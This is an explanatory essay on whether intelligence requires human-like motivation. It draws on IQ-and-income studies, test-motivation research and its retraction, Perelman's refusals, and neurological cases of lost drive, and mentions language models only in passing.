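# Does intelligence require human-like motivation? Quiet people, animals and machines

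## What the question asks and the words it needs

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, to reason and to solve varied problems. Motivation is whatever moves a being to act, including to use that ability. In humans the two nearly always occur together, and people commonly infer that someone is clever from a career, a fortune or a high position in an organisation, which are also results of motivation. This inference is unreliable for beings whose wants differ from the usual human ones. Chimpanzees do not save, some gifted people do not compete, and nobody is sure whether a chatbot wants anything. Whether such beings can be intelligent depends on whether motivation is part of intelligence or only usually accompanies it in humans.

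### The argument from wealth and position

One informal line of reasoning makes motivation of a recognisably human kind indispensable. In steps:

1. People prize intelligence because it brings wealth and social position to those who have it.
2. A being that wants neither wealth nor position will not go after them, so its life will show no such gains.
3. A being whose life shows none of the gains for which people prize intelligence does not count as intelligent.
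4. Therefore a being that wants neither wealth nor position does not count as intelligent.

This argument comes from conversation and has no established author. Someone can tie intelligence to motives without accepting the argument. Guan's Oxford undergraduate thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, traces intelligence to a "network of generative motivations" and the ability to adapt. Yet one of Guan's examples of success without intelligence is a person who makes a lot of money only because house prices in the neighbourhood went up.

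Some evidence supports step 1. In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, a statement first published in the Wall Street Journal and reprinted in the journal *Intelligence* in 1997, Gottfredson (1994) held that IQ is strongly related to educational, occupational, economic and social outcomes, probably more strongly than any other single measurable human trait. Gottfredson added that a high IQ does not guarantee success and that there are many exceptions. There could be no exceptions if success were what made a person intelligent. Researchers can only discover that clever people tend to do well if they can tell who is clever before looking at who did well.

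Step 2 is mostly right, with exceptions such as heirs and people who became famous reluctantly. The problem is in step 3. The quickest reply is that people already call some dolphins and chimpanzees intelligent, though these animals have no money or job titles. People also call a librarian intelligent who reads Greek in the evenings and has twice turned down promotion.

A defender might say that wealth and position were only examples, and that every species has its own equivalents, like food, mates or rank in the group. The librarian presumably wants something too, such as to finish Thucydides. So the reply refutes step 3 as written, but not the vaguer claim that an intelligent being must want *something*.

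Step 3 rests on a confusion between why people value a trait and what the trait is. People value strength for the work it does, and an employer pays a porter for shifting crates. If the porter comes into money and spends the next month on a sofa, the porter is still strong, and a test with a crate would show it. But the strength is no longer useful, and people no longer see everyday evidence of it.

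Not every trait works like that. Someone who never wishes anybody well is not kind. So the porter example shows that step 1 does not support step 3, but it leaves open whether intelligence resembles strength or kindness.

Psychologists distinguish ability, which is what a being could do under suitable conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, in *Intelligence*, a 1996 report for the American Psychological Association, observed that the same person's intellectual performance varies with the occasion, the domain and the criteria used to judge it. Sternberg (2002), in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World*, describes a study of 358 young schoolchildren near Bagamoyo in Tanzania. Researchers gave them reasoning tests, taught the relevant skills for five to ten minutes per test, and tested them again. Their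 scores rose more than those of a comparison group that had no lesson. Their first scores were also a poor guide to their second, with a correlation of about 0.3, against 0.8 in the comparison group. Sternberg suspects that the children were not used to Western-style tests. Anyone who had treated the first scores as a measure of ability would have misjudged many of the children, and lack of interest could presumably hide ability just as well as lack of practice.

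### Four claims in one

"Intelligence requires motivation" can mean at least four different things.

- Intelligence requires human-like drives, the motives typical of humans, such as wanting wealth, status, mates, company or power. The argument from wealth and position is a narrow version of this claim. Quiet people, chimpanzees and dolphins are the obvious cases to try it on.
- Intelligence requires some goal, meaning any standard by which a system's behaviour ranks some outcomes above others, whether or not the system feels anything. A chess program has a goal in this sense. Slime moulds, which are brainless organisms, test the claim from below, and mathematical definitions of intelligence test it in the abstract.
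- Intelligence requires initiative, the starting of thought or action without a prompt from outside. Some patients lose exactly this after brain damage, and language models ordinarily produce text only when something prompts them.
- Intelligence requires sentience, the capacity to have experiences, above all pleasant and unpleasant ones. Philosophers have imagined machines that converse perfectly well without it.

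These claims can be true or false separately, with one exception. If intelligence required human-like drives, it would also require some goal, because those drives are goals. But it could require a goal without requiring human-like drives. A chess program that waits for its opponent's move has a goal but no initiative and, as far as anyone can tell, no feelings. A teenager who does nothing until told has feelings and many human drives, but very little initiative. So showing that dolphins have no use for money would not show that intelligence needs no wants of any kind.

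People have defended quite sweeping positions on both sides. *Desire as Intelligence*, an essay about the robot Andrew in "Bicentennial Man", argues that Andrew passes many popular tests of intelligence but that this is not enough to make him intelligent. It attributes his intelligence to an understanding like ours, and it explains understanding through desire. An opinion piece in the newspaper To Vima argues the opposite, that intellect on its own desires nothing. It draws on Aristotle, who distinguished intellect from desire, and on David Hume, who called reason the slave of the passions.

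Hume held that reasoning alone moves nobody to act, which makes reason and desire two different things. It does not follow that a creature could have reason and no desires at all, because a follower of Hume could add that nobody would reason without some passion to start the reasoning.

### What psychologists put in their definitions

Gottfredson defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The list includes no motives, and Gottfredson says that intelligence tests do not measure character or personality. Her statement represents the views of a good part of the field, though not all of it. She invited 131 experts to sign, and 52 did. Of the 48 who replied and declined, seven did so because they thought the statement did not represent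 the mainstream, and four disputed the concept of general intelligence.

Neisser and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that people differ in their ability to understand complex ideas, adapt to the environment, learn from experience, reason, and overcome obstacles by thinking. This list, too, includes no drives or feelings. They also noted that two dozen prominent theorists, when asked to define intelligence, gave two dozen somewhat different definitions.

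Neither definition requires human-like drives or sentience, but both assume some goal. A plan is for something, an obstacle is only an obstacle to someone trying to get past it, and a creature adapts well or badly by some standard. It is less clear how much of a goal the definitions require. A child sitting a test may care nothing about the puzzles and just adopt the examiner's standard for half an hour. That suggests they need only a being that can work towards a target, even if it has no lasting wants of its own.

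Other psychologists have explicitly included purpose in their definitions of intelligence. David Wechsler, who devised what became the most widely used intelligence test for American adults, defined it as a person's global capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally, and to deal effectively with his environment," according to *David Wechsler, PhD*, a profile by Pearson, the tests' publisher. Wechsler also held that personality and other non-intellective factors contribute to the development of intelligence, which is a claim about causes. A curious child practises more and may become cleverer as a result, but that doesn't make curiosity part of intelligence, just as exercise isn't part of the strength it builds.

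Sternberg defines intelligence as the ability to achieve success in life by one's personal standards, within one's sociocultural context. This definition counts against the argument from wealth and position, because a person whose standard is a quiet life, and who is able to secure one, qualifies as intelligent. The definition is hard to apply to a being with no standards at all, because "success" has no meaning for such a being.

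Neisser and colleagues contrast the analytic problems in tests, which other people have formulated and which tend to hold little intrinsic interest, with practical problems, which someone first has to notice and which "require motivation and personal involvement". If they are right, a standard test could give top marks to a person who can solve any problem they are given but lacks the initiative to notice one themselves. The score would not settle whether to call that person highly intelligent.

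*Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* (Snyderman and Rothman, 1987) reports the answers of 661 psychologists and educational specialists, who were given 13 descriptions and ticked those they thought were important elements of intelligence. Of those who answered, 99.3% ticked abstract thinking or reasoning and 97.7% ticked problem solving. Only 24% ticked goal-directedness, and achievement motivation came last with 18.9%, behind sharpness of the senses.

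The same experts gave motivation much more weight when asked about test scores. On a scale from 1 (of little importance) to 4 (very important), they rated achievement motivation at 2.87 on average and persistence at 2.96. Most of them treated motivation as an influence on performance rather than a part of ability. Snyderman and Rothman concede that a consensus does not settle an issue of fact, and nearly a quarter of the respondents did consider goal-directedness part of intelligence. Still, step 3 of the argument does not rest on how specialists generally use the word "intelligence".

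### Intelligence as a judgement by observers

In *What is intelligent life?*, a 2024 essay in the magazine Aeon, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam doubt that there is anything for these definitions to define. They regard intelligence as a label that people apply to a jumble of independent traits that helped human ancestors thrive. Observers use the label when someone or something achieves an outcome they did not expect. Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real, but only for a viewer who stands in the right place. California ground squirrels, for instance, chew up shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their bodies to disguise their scent, which strikes people as clever. Nobody is impressed when the same squirrels freeze in front of a car, although freezing is also a time-tested routine that usually saves them from predators that are sensitive to movement.

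The argument from wealth and position is strongest if "intelligent" only marks success as humans see it, because a being with no such success might then never be called intelligent. Desmond and Haslam do not draw that conclusion. They call the version of human history that runs from hand-axes to Nobel Prizes and accumulated wealth stylised and narrow, and they also count not being eaten by a leopard as a success.

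One of their own examples also counts against the strong reading of their view. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when the prey is out of sight. This surprised people, but Desmond and Haslam point out that the surprise did not change what the spiders had been doing. The spiders had an ability before anybody noticed it, and the ability is what the psychologists were trying to define.

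In F.D. Flam's ThePrint column *AI thinks it’s smart. Chimps may beg to differ*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik likens intelligence to nobility, a notion that conflates social status with good character and has for centuries helped to justify hoarding power and wealth. If people do treat intelligence as a kind of title, someone without a position would seem to lack it, which would explain why step 3 sounds plausible at all.

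What people count as intelligence also varies from place to place. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a village of Luo people in rural Kenya and found that four DhoLuo words together cover the meaning of the English word. Sternberg, who took part in the study, translates *rieko* as knowledge and skills, *luoro* as respect, *winjo* as comprehension of how to handle real-life problems, and *paro* as initiative. The Luo concept therefore includes initiative but not wealth.

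The researchers also asked peers, teachers and other adults to rate the village children on these qualities. Only the ratings for *rieko* correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with school achievement in English and mathematics. Children rated high on initiative did not reliably score well. Either initiative and tested ability are separate qualities even where one concept covers both, or the tests don't measure something that the neighbours can see.

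Neisser and colleagues cite a study in which parents in San Jose, California, described what makes a first-grade child intelligent. Immigrants from Cambodia, Mexico, the Philippines and Vietnam, as well as Mexican Americans born in the United States, gave motivation, social skills and practical school skills at least as much weight as cognitive traits. Only Anglo-American parents gave cognitive traits more weight. Two parents from that study could therefore agree about everything a capable but passive child can do and still disagree about whether the child is intelligent.

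## Quiet and unambitious people

A capable child who lacks ambition may grow into an adult with a modest job, and someone who judges intelligence by wealth and position would conclude that this adult has modest intelligence. Psychologists can check how reliable such judgments are, because they have test scores from the childhood or late teens of hundreds of thousands of people whose later earnings are on record. Test scores are not the same as intelligence, but these were recorded before the people's careers began, so their salaries can't have influenced them.

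### How much a salary reveals

Strenze (2015), in *Intelligence and socioeconomic success*, reprints a 2007 meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Strenze included only studies from western countries that tested people when they were young and recorded their education, occupation or income at least three years later. He excluded studies of a single firm, a single profession or college graduates, because people in such groups have already been selected and differ little in ability. In the studies Strenze considers best, participants were on average under 19 when tested and over 29 when researchers recorded these outcomes.

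A correlation of 0 means that one measure doesn't help predict the other along a straight line, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts the other perfectly. The square of the correlation is the share of variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for.

| Outcome in the best studies | Samples | People | Correlation with test score | Share of variance | Chance that the more successful of two people has the higher score |
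|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 20 | 26,504 | 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
| Occupation | 21 | 43,304 | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |
| Income | 15 | 29,152 | 0.23 | 5% | 57% |

The last column assumes that both measures follow a bell curve. A coin toss would score 50%.

On the same assumption, someone whose income is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2%) has an expected IQ of 107, where the average is 100. Someone equally far below average in income has an expected IQ of 93. Both estimates are very imprecise, because the IQs of people at any one income vary almost as widely as those of the whole population (a standard deviation of about 14.6 points instead of 15). Education predicts IQ much better than income does, though it still leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained.

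These figures flatter the connection slightly, since Strenze corrected them for measurement error. Without that correction the figure for income is 0.19.

Test scores are not a bad predictor of income by the standards of the field, because income is hard to predict from anything. The strongest predictor Strenze lists is level of education, with a correlation of 0.29, while parental income correlates at 0.20. It would be wrong to attribute the 95% of the variance that test scores leave unexplained to ambition. Conscientiousness (being diligent and organised) correlates with income at only 0.07, and extroversion at 0.10. Personality questionnaires may measure ambition poorly, but luck, health, family and the local job market must account for a lot of the remaining variance.

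Strenze also tabulates outcomes unrelated to money, including procrastination, which means needlessly putting off things one intends to do. Across 14 samples, its correlation with intelligence is 0.03, so intelligent people seem to procrastinate about as much as everyone else. If intelligence and the tendency to act promptly were aspects of one trait, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

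### The very rich and the very poor

An overall correlation could hide a stronger link at the extremes, and people are most inclined to see genius at the top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) examined that group by comparing Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test, taken at 18 or 19, with their wages over 11 years around the age of 40. The sample was 59,387 men, according to Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023).

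Men's average scores rose with pay over most of the range, but levelled off above about €60,000 a year at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Linköping University (2023) reported that these top earners made twice as much as the men in the next 2%, and concluded that high income does not show high intelligence. Scores also levelled off, though less markedly, when jobs were ranked by prestige.

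Luck can produce such a plateau even where ability helps everyone who has it. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the mechanism with a model by the researchers Denrell and Liu:

1. Give a large number of imaginary workers different levels of skill, with very few at the top and many in the middle.
2. Let each worker's success depend partly on skill and partly on chance, and let an early success make the next one likelier.
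3. Look at the most successful. A few are brilliant. Many more are moderately skilled workers who had a run of luck, simply because there were so many of them to begin with.

If the chance element is strong enough, the average skill of the most successful group can even fall below that of the group beneath.

Studies in Finland and Norway found a different pattern from Sweden's, one less helpful to the critic of step 3. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, a preliminary note, repeated the analysis with about 336,000 Finnish conscripts and found that average scores did not plateau but rose faster and faster towards the top of the earnings scale. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), found the same shape in Finland and Norway, with over 350,000 men in each country.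 The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Terviö called the difference from Sweden a mystery. The Finnish earnings include income from a man's own business while the Swedish study counted only wages, and the top 1% of the Swedish sample is only about 590 men, but nobody has shown that either fact explains the difference.

So a very high income may be moderately good evidence of a high test score, at least in Finland and Norway. But the argument from wealth and position infers a lack of intelligence from a lack of money, and that inference fails in the Nordic data regardless of which country's results for top earners are right. Bratsberg and colleagues report that almost no top earners have the lowest scores, while some high-scoring men earn very little. In Terviö's Finnish figures, a quarter of the men at the 10th percentile of earnings score higher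 than the typical man at the 80th. Some of these men were probably ill or living abroad. Others may not have cared much about money, which a tax register doesn't record.

The Finnish army also asks its conscripts 218 yes-or-no questions about themselves and scores the answers on traits such as self-confidence and motivation to lead. Later earnings rise with these scores much as they do with scores on the reasoning test, yet the two sets of scores correlate at only 0.41. Evidently, many young men reason well but have little motivation to lead, and many others are the opposite.

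### Savings are a different matter from pay

*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) examined how IQ relates to yearly income and to wealth, meaning what a person has kept. It used a survey that has followed a large group of Americans since 1979. The 7,403 people in the analysis had taken a military aptitude test, and they reported their finances in 2004, when they were around 40 or a little older. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, after adjusting for other differences between people. Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

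Scientific American pointed out the oddity that people with an IQ of 105 had a higher average net worth than people with an IQ of 110. In Ohio State University's release *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), Zagorsky noted that few of the cars in university parking lots are Porsches. About 6% of people with IQs above 125 had maxed out their credit cards, and 11% occasionally missed payments. Zagorsky thought that clever people might save less than others. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), he also suspected that patience, tolerance of risk and resistance to social pressure matter more than intelligence for getting rich.

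The null result for wealth is less secure than it sounds. Zagorsky compared people in similar circumstances, and intelligence may have helped some of them reach those circumstances. More recently, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that among Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, test scores predicted income from capital, such as interest, dividends and gains on property, almost three times as strongly as they predicted earnings from work. The gap remained large after they accounted for education, occupation, savings, inheritance and parents. They measured income from capital rather than net worth, and studied Swedes rather than Americans, but it would still be rash to conclude that intelligence is unrelated to wealth.

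The economic model in that Swedish paper allows for people like the librarian who keeps turning down promotion. They are highly skilled but find extra work unusually burdensome, for example because they care about their life outside it, so they choose fewer hours and earn less than they could. Economists don't find this paradoxical, because their models separate what a person *can* earn from what a person *wants* to earn.

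### When the scores are alike

A sharper test of the difference between ability and ambition is to compare people with nearly the same high scores and see what separates those who rose from those who did not. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, began a study in the early 1920s that allows this comparison. It followed about 1,500 Californian children, nearly all with IQs of 135 or more, and continued after his death. Strenze left the study out of the meta-analysis because its range of scores is so narrow, but that narrow range makes it useful here.

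In *The Gifted Child Grows Up* (1947), Terman and Melita Oden compared the 150 most successful men of the group with the 150 least successful. Judges sorted the men by how far each had used his superior intellectual ability. The two sets' childhood IQs differed by only a few points, and their grades were about equal in elementary school but diverged in high school. Nine in ten of the successful men finished college, compared with fewer than four in ten of the others.

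The men rated themselves on a list of traits, and their wives and parents rated them too. The groups differed most in persistence, in working towards goals rather than drifting, in self-confidence and in freedom from feelings of inferiority. Terman's summary was that the greatest contrast lay in emotional and social adjustment and in the drive to achieve.

The study cannot show that drive caused the success. The raters knew how each man had turned out, and it is easy to remember a prosperous son as persistent. The successful men were also more likely to have fathers with degrees, and they all started work around the time of the Great Depression, when a father's connections must have helped. Still, the judges were asked how far each man had used his ability, and that question only makes sense if ability can go unused, as the porter's strength did.

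### A mathematician who refused the prizes

In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted three papers online that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about a century old. The conjecture says, roughly, that if every loop in a finite three-dimensional space without an edge can shrink to a point, the space is a version of the three-dimensional sphere. Perelman did not send the papers to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking them and found the proof correct.

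In 2006 the International Mathematical Union offered Perelman the Fields Medal, the best-known award in mathematics, and he declined it. By then he had given up a research post in St Petersburg. He told Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber, who visited him for *Manifold Destiny*, a 2006 New Yorker article, that if the proof was correct, no other recognition was needed. In 2010 he also turned down a one-million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute for the same work, and said that the American mathematician Richard Hamilton, whose methods the proof had built on, had contributed just as much.

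The argument from wealth and position has a universal conclusion, so one clear exception refutes it. Nobody who can follow the proof doubts that its author is intelligent, and the refusals changed nobody's mind about that.

But Perelman is a single, unusual case. His ability is famous because he spent years on a problem that other people already considered important. Someone equally able who had spent those years on crosswords would be unknown. His refusals also came from strong feelings about fairness and credit, which are very human motives. His case shows that a person can do without two particular human-like drives, but it doesn't show that a person can do without all of them.

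### How talk passes for ability

Most people never prove a conjecture, and their colleagues never see their test scores, so people in offices and classrooms judge one another's intelligence largely by what they hear each other say. This puts quiet people at a disadvantage that has little to do with their ability.

For *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?* (2009), Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff gave students a questionnaire on dominance, the tendency to behave assertively and take charge. They then put the students into groups of four strangers and gave each group a joint task. Afterwards, both the other group members and outside observers who watched video recordings rated the dominant students as more competent.

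To test whether this was true, Anderson and Kilduff ran a second experiment in which groups worked on mathematical problems with definite answers, and they had the students' own mathematics scores for comparison. The dominant students again came across as more competent, but they were no better at mathematics than the rest. They spoke up sooner and offered more answers. On 94% of the problems, the group settled on the first answer anyone proposed, so a student who had the right answer but waited for a pause would often have been too late.

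In *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020), Neil MacLaren and colleagues examined whether people who talk more are more likely to become leaders, whatever the quality of what they say. Small groups of students played a military or a business computer game together and then named the members they regarded as leaders. Those who had spoken longer got more votes, even after the researchers allowed for intelligence, personality and gender. Men also got more votes than women who had talked as much.

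Both experiments used students who met for about an hour, and colleagues who have worked together for ten years presumably judge each other's ability better. In Strenze's table, intelligence correlates at 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, and at 0.33 with how productive the group is under that leader. A person's position is therefore some evidence of ability, but it also depends a good deal on how much they talk. People who infer low intelligence from a low position will be wrong most often about those who are able but say little.

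### Autistic children on two tests

Tests that depend on conversation can lead to a similar mistake. Michelle Dawson and colleagues gave 38 autistic children two well-known intelligence tests in *The level and nature of autistic intelligence* (2007). One was the children's version of Wechsler's test, which has about a dozen subtests. In many of them, an examiner asks questions aloud and the child has to answer in words, for instance by defining a term or explaining what to do in an everyday situation. The other was Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the child picks the missing piece of a pattern. The puzzles become hard, but the child hardly needs to speak or understand speech.

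The autistic children averaged around the 26th percentile on the Wechsler scale and around the 56th on Raven's matrices. For some of them the gap was more than 70 percentile points. A third of the group scored in the range of intellectual disability on the Wechsler scale, but only one in twenty did on Raven's. Children without autism in the comparison group did about equally well on both tests.

In a later study, *The level and nature of autistic intelligence revisited* (2009), Sven Bölte and colleagues again found that autistic people scored higher on Raven's matrices than on Wechsler tests, but the difference was much smaller and appeared only in those with Wechsler IQs below 85. Researchers also disagree about which test measures intelligence more accurately. Raven's matrices cover one kind of reasoning, and a child who is excellent at patterns but poor at explaining everyday situations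 may simply have uneven abilities.

Even with the smaller gap, a low score on a test that involves a lot of conversation is weak evidence that a child cannot reason, just as the Tanzanian schoolchildren's first scores were. It also doesn't show that the child lacks the will to succeed. Neither test is designed to measure what the children wanted, and some may have enjoyed the patterns and found the questions tiresome.

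### Do the tests measure willingness to try?

If test scores depend heavily on wanting to do well, all the evidence so far is in doubt. The studies of income would have compared ambition at 18 with ambition at 40, rather than ability with ambition, and Terman's gifted children would have been the ones who liked to please the adult testing them.

In Bet On It's *What Is IQ*, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls being surprised that IQ tests predict so much about people's lives, since people usually aren't paid for a high score. His colleague Tyler Cowen replied that people try out of pride. If Cowen is right, a test score depends on a human-like drive, and a person without pride would look stupid.

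For over a decade, the main evidence on this came from Duckworth, Quinn and colleagues (2011), in *Role of test motivation in intelligence testing*. They pooled experiments in which only some participants received money or another reward for a good score. Across 46 samples totalling 2,008 people, rewards raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations, or 9.6 IQ points. According to Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011), people who had initially scored above average gained only about four points, while those who had scored below average gained almost 15. In a second part of the paper, observers watched videos of adolescent boys taking an IQ test and rated how motivated they seemed.

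A fifteen-point effect would have been a serious problem, because a bored teenager of average ability who didn't care about the test could have scored as low as the bottom sixth of the population.

Much of the effect came from fraudulent research. Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025) traces the fraud to the child psychologist Stephen Breuning, whom the US National Institute of Mental Health found guilty of fabricating results in 1987. That investigation covered only federally funded work, so a 1978 paper by Breuning and Zella on rewards and IQ scores stayed in the literature. The psychologist Russell Warne collected evidence that it was fraudulent too, and the journal retracted it in January 2025. According to Warne's *The Impact of Motivation on IQ* (2025), the 1978 paper supplied almost a quarter of the data for the 2011 analysis,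 and its effects were larger than those in nearly all the other studies. Duckworth and her co-authors retracted the 2011 analysis in May 2025.

Their retraction notice, which Warne summarises, gives new estimates. Removing Breuning's data reduces the effect from 0.64 to 0.47 standard deviations (7.1 IQ points). The remaining studies also show strong signs of publication bias, meaning that experiments with large effects were more likely to be published. Adjusting for this bias reduces the effect to 0.16 standard deviations (2.4 points), which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

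Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac had found nearly the same figure in three new experiments with 1,351 adult volunteers, some of whom could earn money by improving their scores. *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way* (2022) reports that the rewards raised scores by about 2.5 points. Bates and Gignac registered their plans in advance and published their data, which makes their result more trustworthy than an average of experiments from 1994 and earlier. Warne concludes that IQ is not just a measure of motivation to take a test. Warne was writing on the website of a company that sells online IQ tests and has an interest in that conclusion, but the lower estimate comes from Duckworth and colleagues themselves, who had reason to prefer the higher one.

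A weaker form of the objection survives. Payment experiments compare people who are trying with people who are trying a little harder, so they do not measure how far scores would fall if people stopped trying. Warne grants that a bored examinee who answers at random will do terribly. Studies of volunteers also miss the most reluctant people, because they did not volunteer. The claim that rewards help low scorers most now has little support, because Breuning and Zella's supposed participants were pupils in special education classes. But Bates and Gignac studied healthy adults, so their result does not settle the question for uncooperative twelve-year-olds. Duckworth told Warne that a new version of the analysis was under way.

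Ability is what a being could do under suitable conditions. Strenze, following the psychologist John Carroll, names two such conditions, sufficient motivation and opportunity. These results fit that definition well, since a person needs to care enough to read the questions and think about them, but more eagerness than that adds very little. Most people evidently care that much without being paid, whether out of pride, politeness or mild enjoyment of puzzles.

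Ambition differs from the effort a test requires because it has to last for years and aim at something such as money, rank or reputation. Like the child who adopts an examiner's standard, the librarian could give an IQ test full attention because a friend had asked, and still have no more wish to run the library than before. An hour of such effort is enough to show ability, and it doesn't require ambition.

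Showing intelligence on a test still requires an hour's effort, though. The least ambitious people in these studies turned up, listened to the instructions and picked up the pencil. Some patients with brain damage no longer do these things unless someone prompts them.

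## Patients who lose their drive after brain damage

Neurologists call this condition loss of psychic self-activation, or auto-activation deficit. It usually follows damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that exchange signals with the frontal lobes and help start movements. The patients are awake and can move, but left alone they may sit for hours without speaking or starting anything. Many say their minds are empty during this time. Yet a question, an instruction or other outside stimulation can bring back normal responses, according to Laplane and Dubois (2001) in *Auto-Activation Deficit*. The effect wears off soon after the stimulation stops.

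### Waiting for the first question

Habib (2004), in *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, describes a 60-year-old university professor who used to start work at three in the morning. Then small strokes damaged the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had to force himself out of bed, and he ate on principle, without appetite. He still did some teaching as a routine and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first. In seven years of appointments with his neurologist, he never started the conversation, but sat in silence until the first question. He would answer it briefly and sensibly, and explain that he had been thinking of nothing.

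The professor did not seem sad, bored or anxious. His intellectual functioning was high and his memory was intact. He did badly on only one test, the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which a person has to work out an unstated sorting rule as the examiner says "right" or "wrong". After 50 attempts he had not found the first rule.

For other patients the inertia was dangerous. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man with two brain tumours who dived into his swimming pool, took a couple of strokes, stopped and sank. He realised that he was drowning and knew that a few strong kicks would bring him back up, but he had no impulse to kick and did not do so until he saw his daughter coming to save him.

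The Paris neurologist Dominique Laplane described the first modern case in 1981, in a patient whose brain damage followed a wasp sting. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) described three patients who had become inert after poisoning damaged their brains. They had normal intellectual capacities and few or no problems with movement, and their inertia lifted when someone stimulated them. By 1989 the Paris group had studied eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect. Brain scans of seven of them showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, although the damage seemed to lie mainly in the basal ganglia.

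Such damage does not always have this effect. *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* is a review of patients with damage confined to the basal ganglia. Abulia, a loss of will, occurred in 28% of those with damage to the caudate nucleus and 10% of those with damage to the neighbouring lentiform nucleus.

Only the patients can say whether their minds are empty, and people who rarely volunteer a remark might not bother to report their thoughts. A sleep study makes their reports more believable. According to Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013), the neurologist Isabelle Arnulf and her colleagues woke patients from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and some whose minds were blank by day described dreams. So these patients can report what is in their minds when something is there.

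The emptiness isn't always complete either. Although nobody had asked for it, one of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine, which is a goal in the thin sense of the word.

### A patient whose drive came back

If intellectual performance depended heavily on drive, it would improve when drive returned. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, could check this in a patient, LD, whom they followed for three years. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide with eight years of schooling. A heroin overdose stopped his circulation and put him in a coma for 15 days, and scans later showed extensive damage to the basal ganglia on both sides. When he woke up, he did not talk or start any activity unless someone stimulated him.

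Three years later LD was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He also reported feeling more emotion, having more thoughts and dreaming again. On a scale of disorders of action and motivation, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between month 15 and month 36. His cognitive scores hardly changed over the same period. In the table, a dash marks a test that LD did not take.

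| Test | Typical score of healthy people | Month 4 | Month 15 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-mental state examination (brief screening) | 28 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Mattis dementia rating scale | 140 | 111 | 124 | 127 |
| Verbal part of the Wechsler adult test | 100 | – | 79 | 84 |
| Raven's matrices | 100 | – | 99 | 92 |
| Words produced that begin with a given letter | 16 | – | 3 | 9 |
| Card-sorting rules named correctly | 14 | – | 2 | 3 |
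| Cards sorted correctly after an explicit cue | 23 | – | 24 | 24 |

The most informative score is the 99 on Raven's matrices at month 15, when LD solved the puzzles as well as an average person although his drive was still far below its later level. His later score of 92 is about half a standard deviation lower, which may only be ordinary variation between sittings. If his performance depended heavily on drive, we would expect his score to have risen as his drive increased.

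LD's case doesn't clearly show lost drive with an intact intellect, though, because he also had a poor memory and a dysexecutive syndrome, meaning trouble with planning, switching between rules and holding back automatic responses. Nobody tested him before the overdose, so it is hard to tell how much of his low verbal score came from brain damage and how much from a short education.

At month 4, LD's lack of initiative was so severe that he completed only part of the test battery. An examiner who counted missing answers as wrong would have badly underestimated him. His scores on the two screening tests had risen by month 15, perhaps because his brain was healing or because he had become more ready to answer. Riveros and colleagues first rated his drive at month 15, so their figures are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

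LD's worst results came on tasks where he had to produce an idea himself. He could name very few of the rules for sorting a set of cards, but when the examiner gave him an explicit cue, he sorted them as well as a healthy person. At month 36 he recalled 13 words without cues, compared with about 39 for healthy people. With cues he recalled 40, compared with their 46 or so. Apart from some gain in producing words, these weaknesses stayed even though his initiative in daily life largely returned. Deciding to go to the shops and thinking of a sorting rule therefore apparently depend on different processes.

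### Can drive and intellect fail separately?

A patient who has lost drive but kept intellect is not proof that the two depend on separate systems. Drive may just be more fragile, so that moderate damage destroys it while greater damage would destroy both. To rule this out, neurologists look for a second patient who has lost intellect but kept drive, which should not happen if drive is simply more fragile. Together, the two patients form a double dissociation.

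Riveros and colleagues cite two patients who come close to such a pair. Both had damage to the pallidum, another part of the basal ganglia. One had damage to the lower part on both sides, and had a behavioural disorder but no executive problems. The other had damage to the upper part, and had executive problems but no loss of self-activation.

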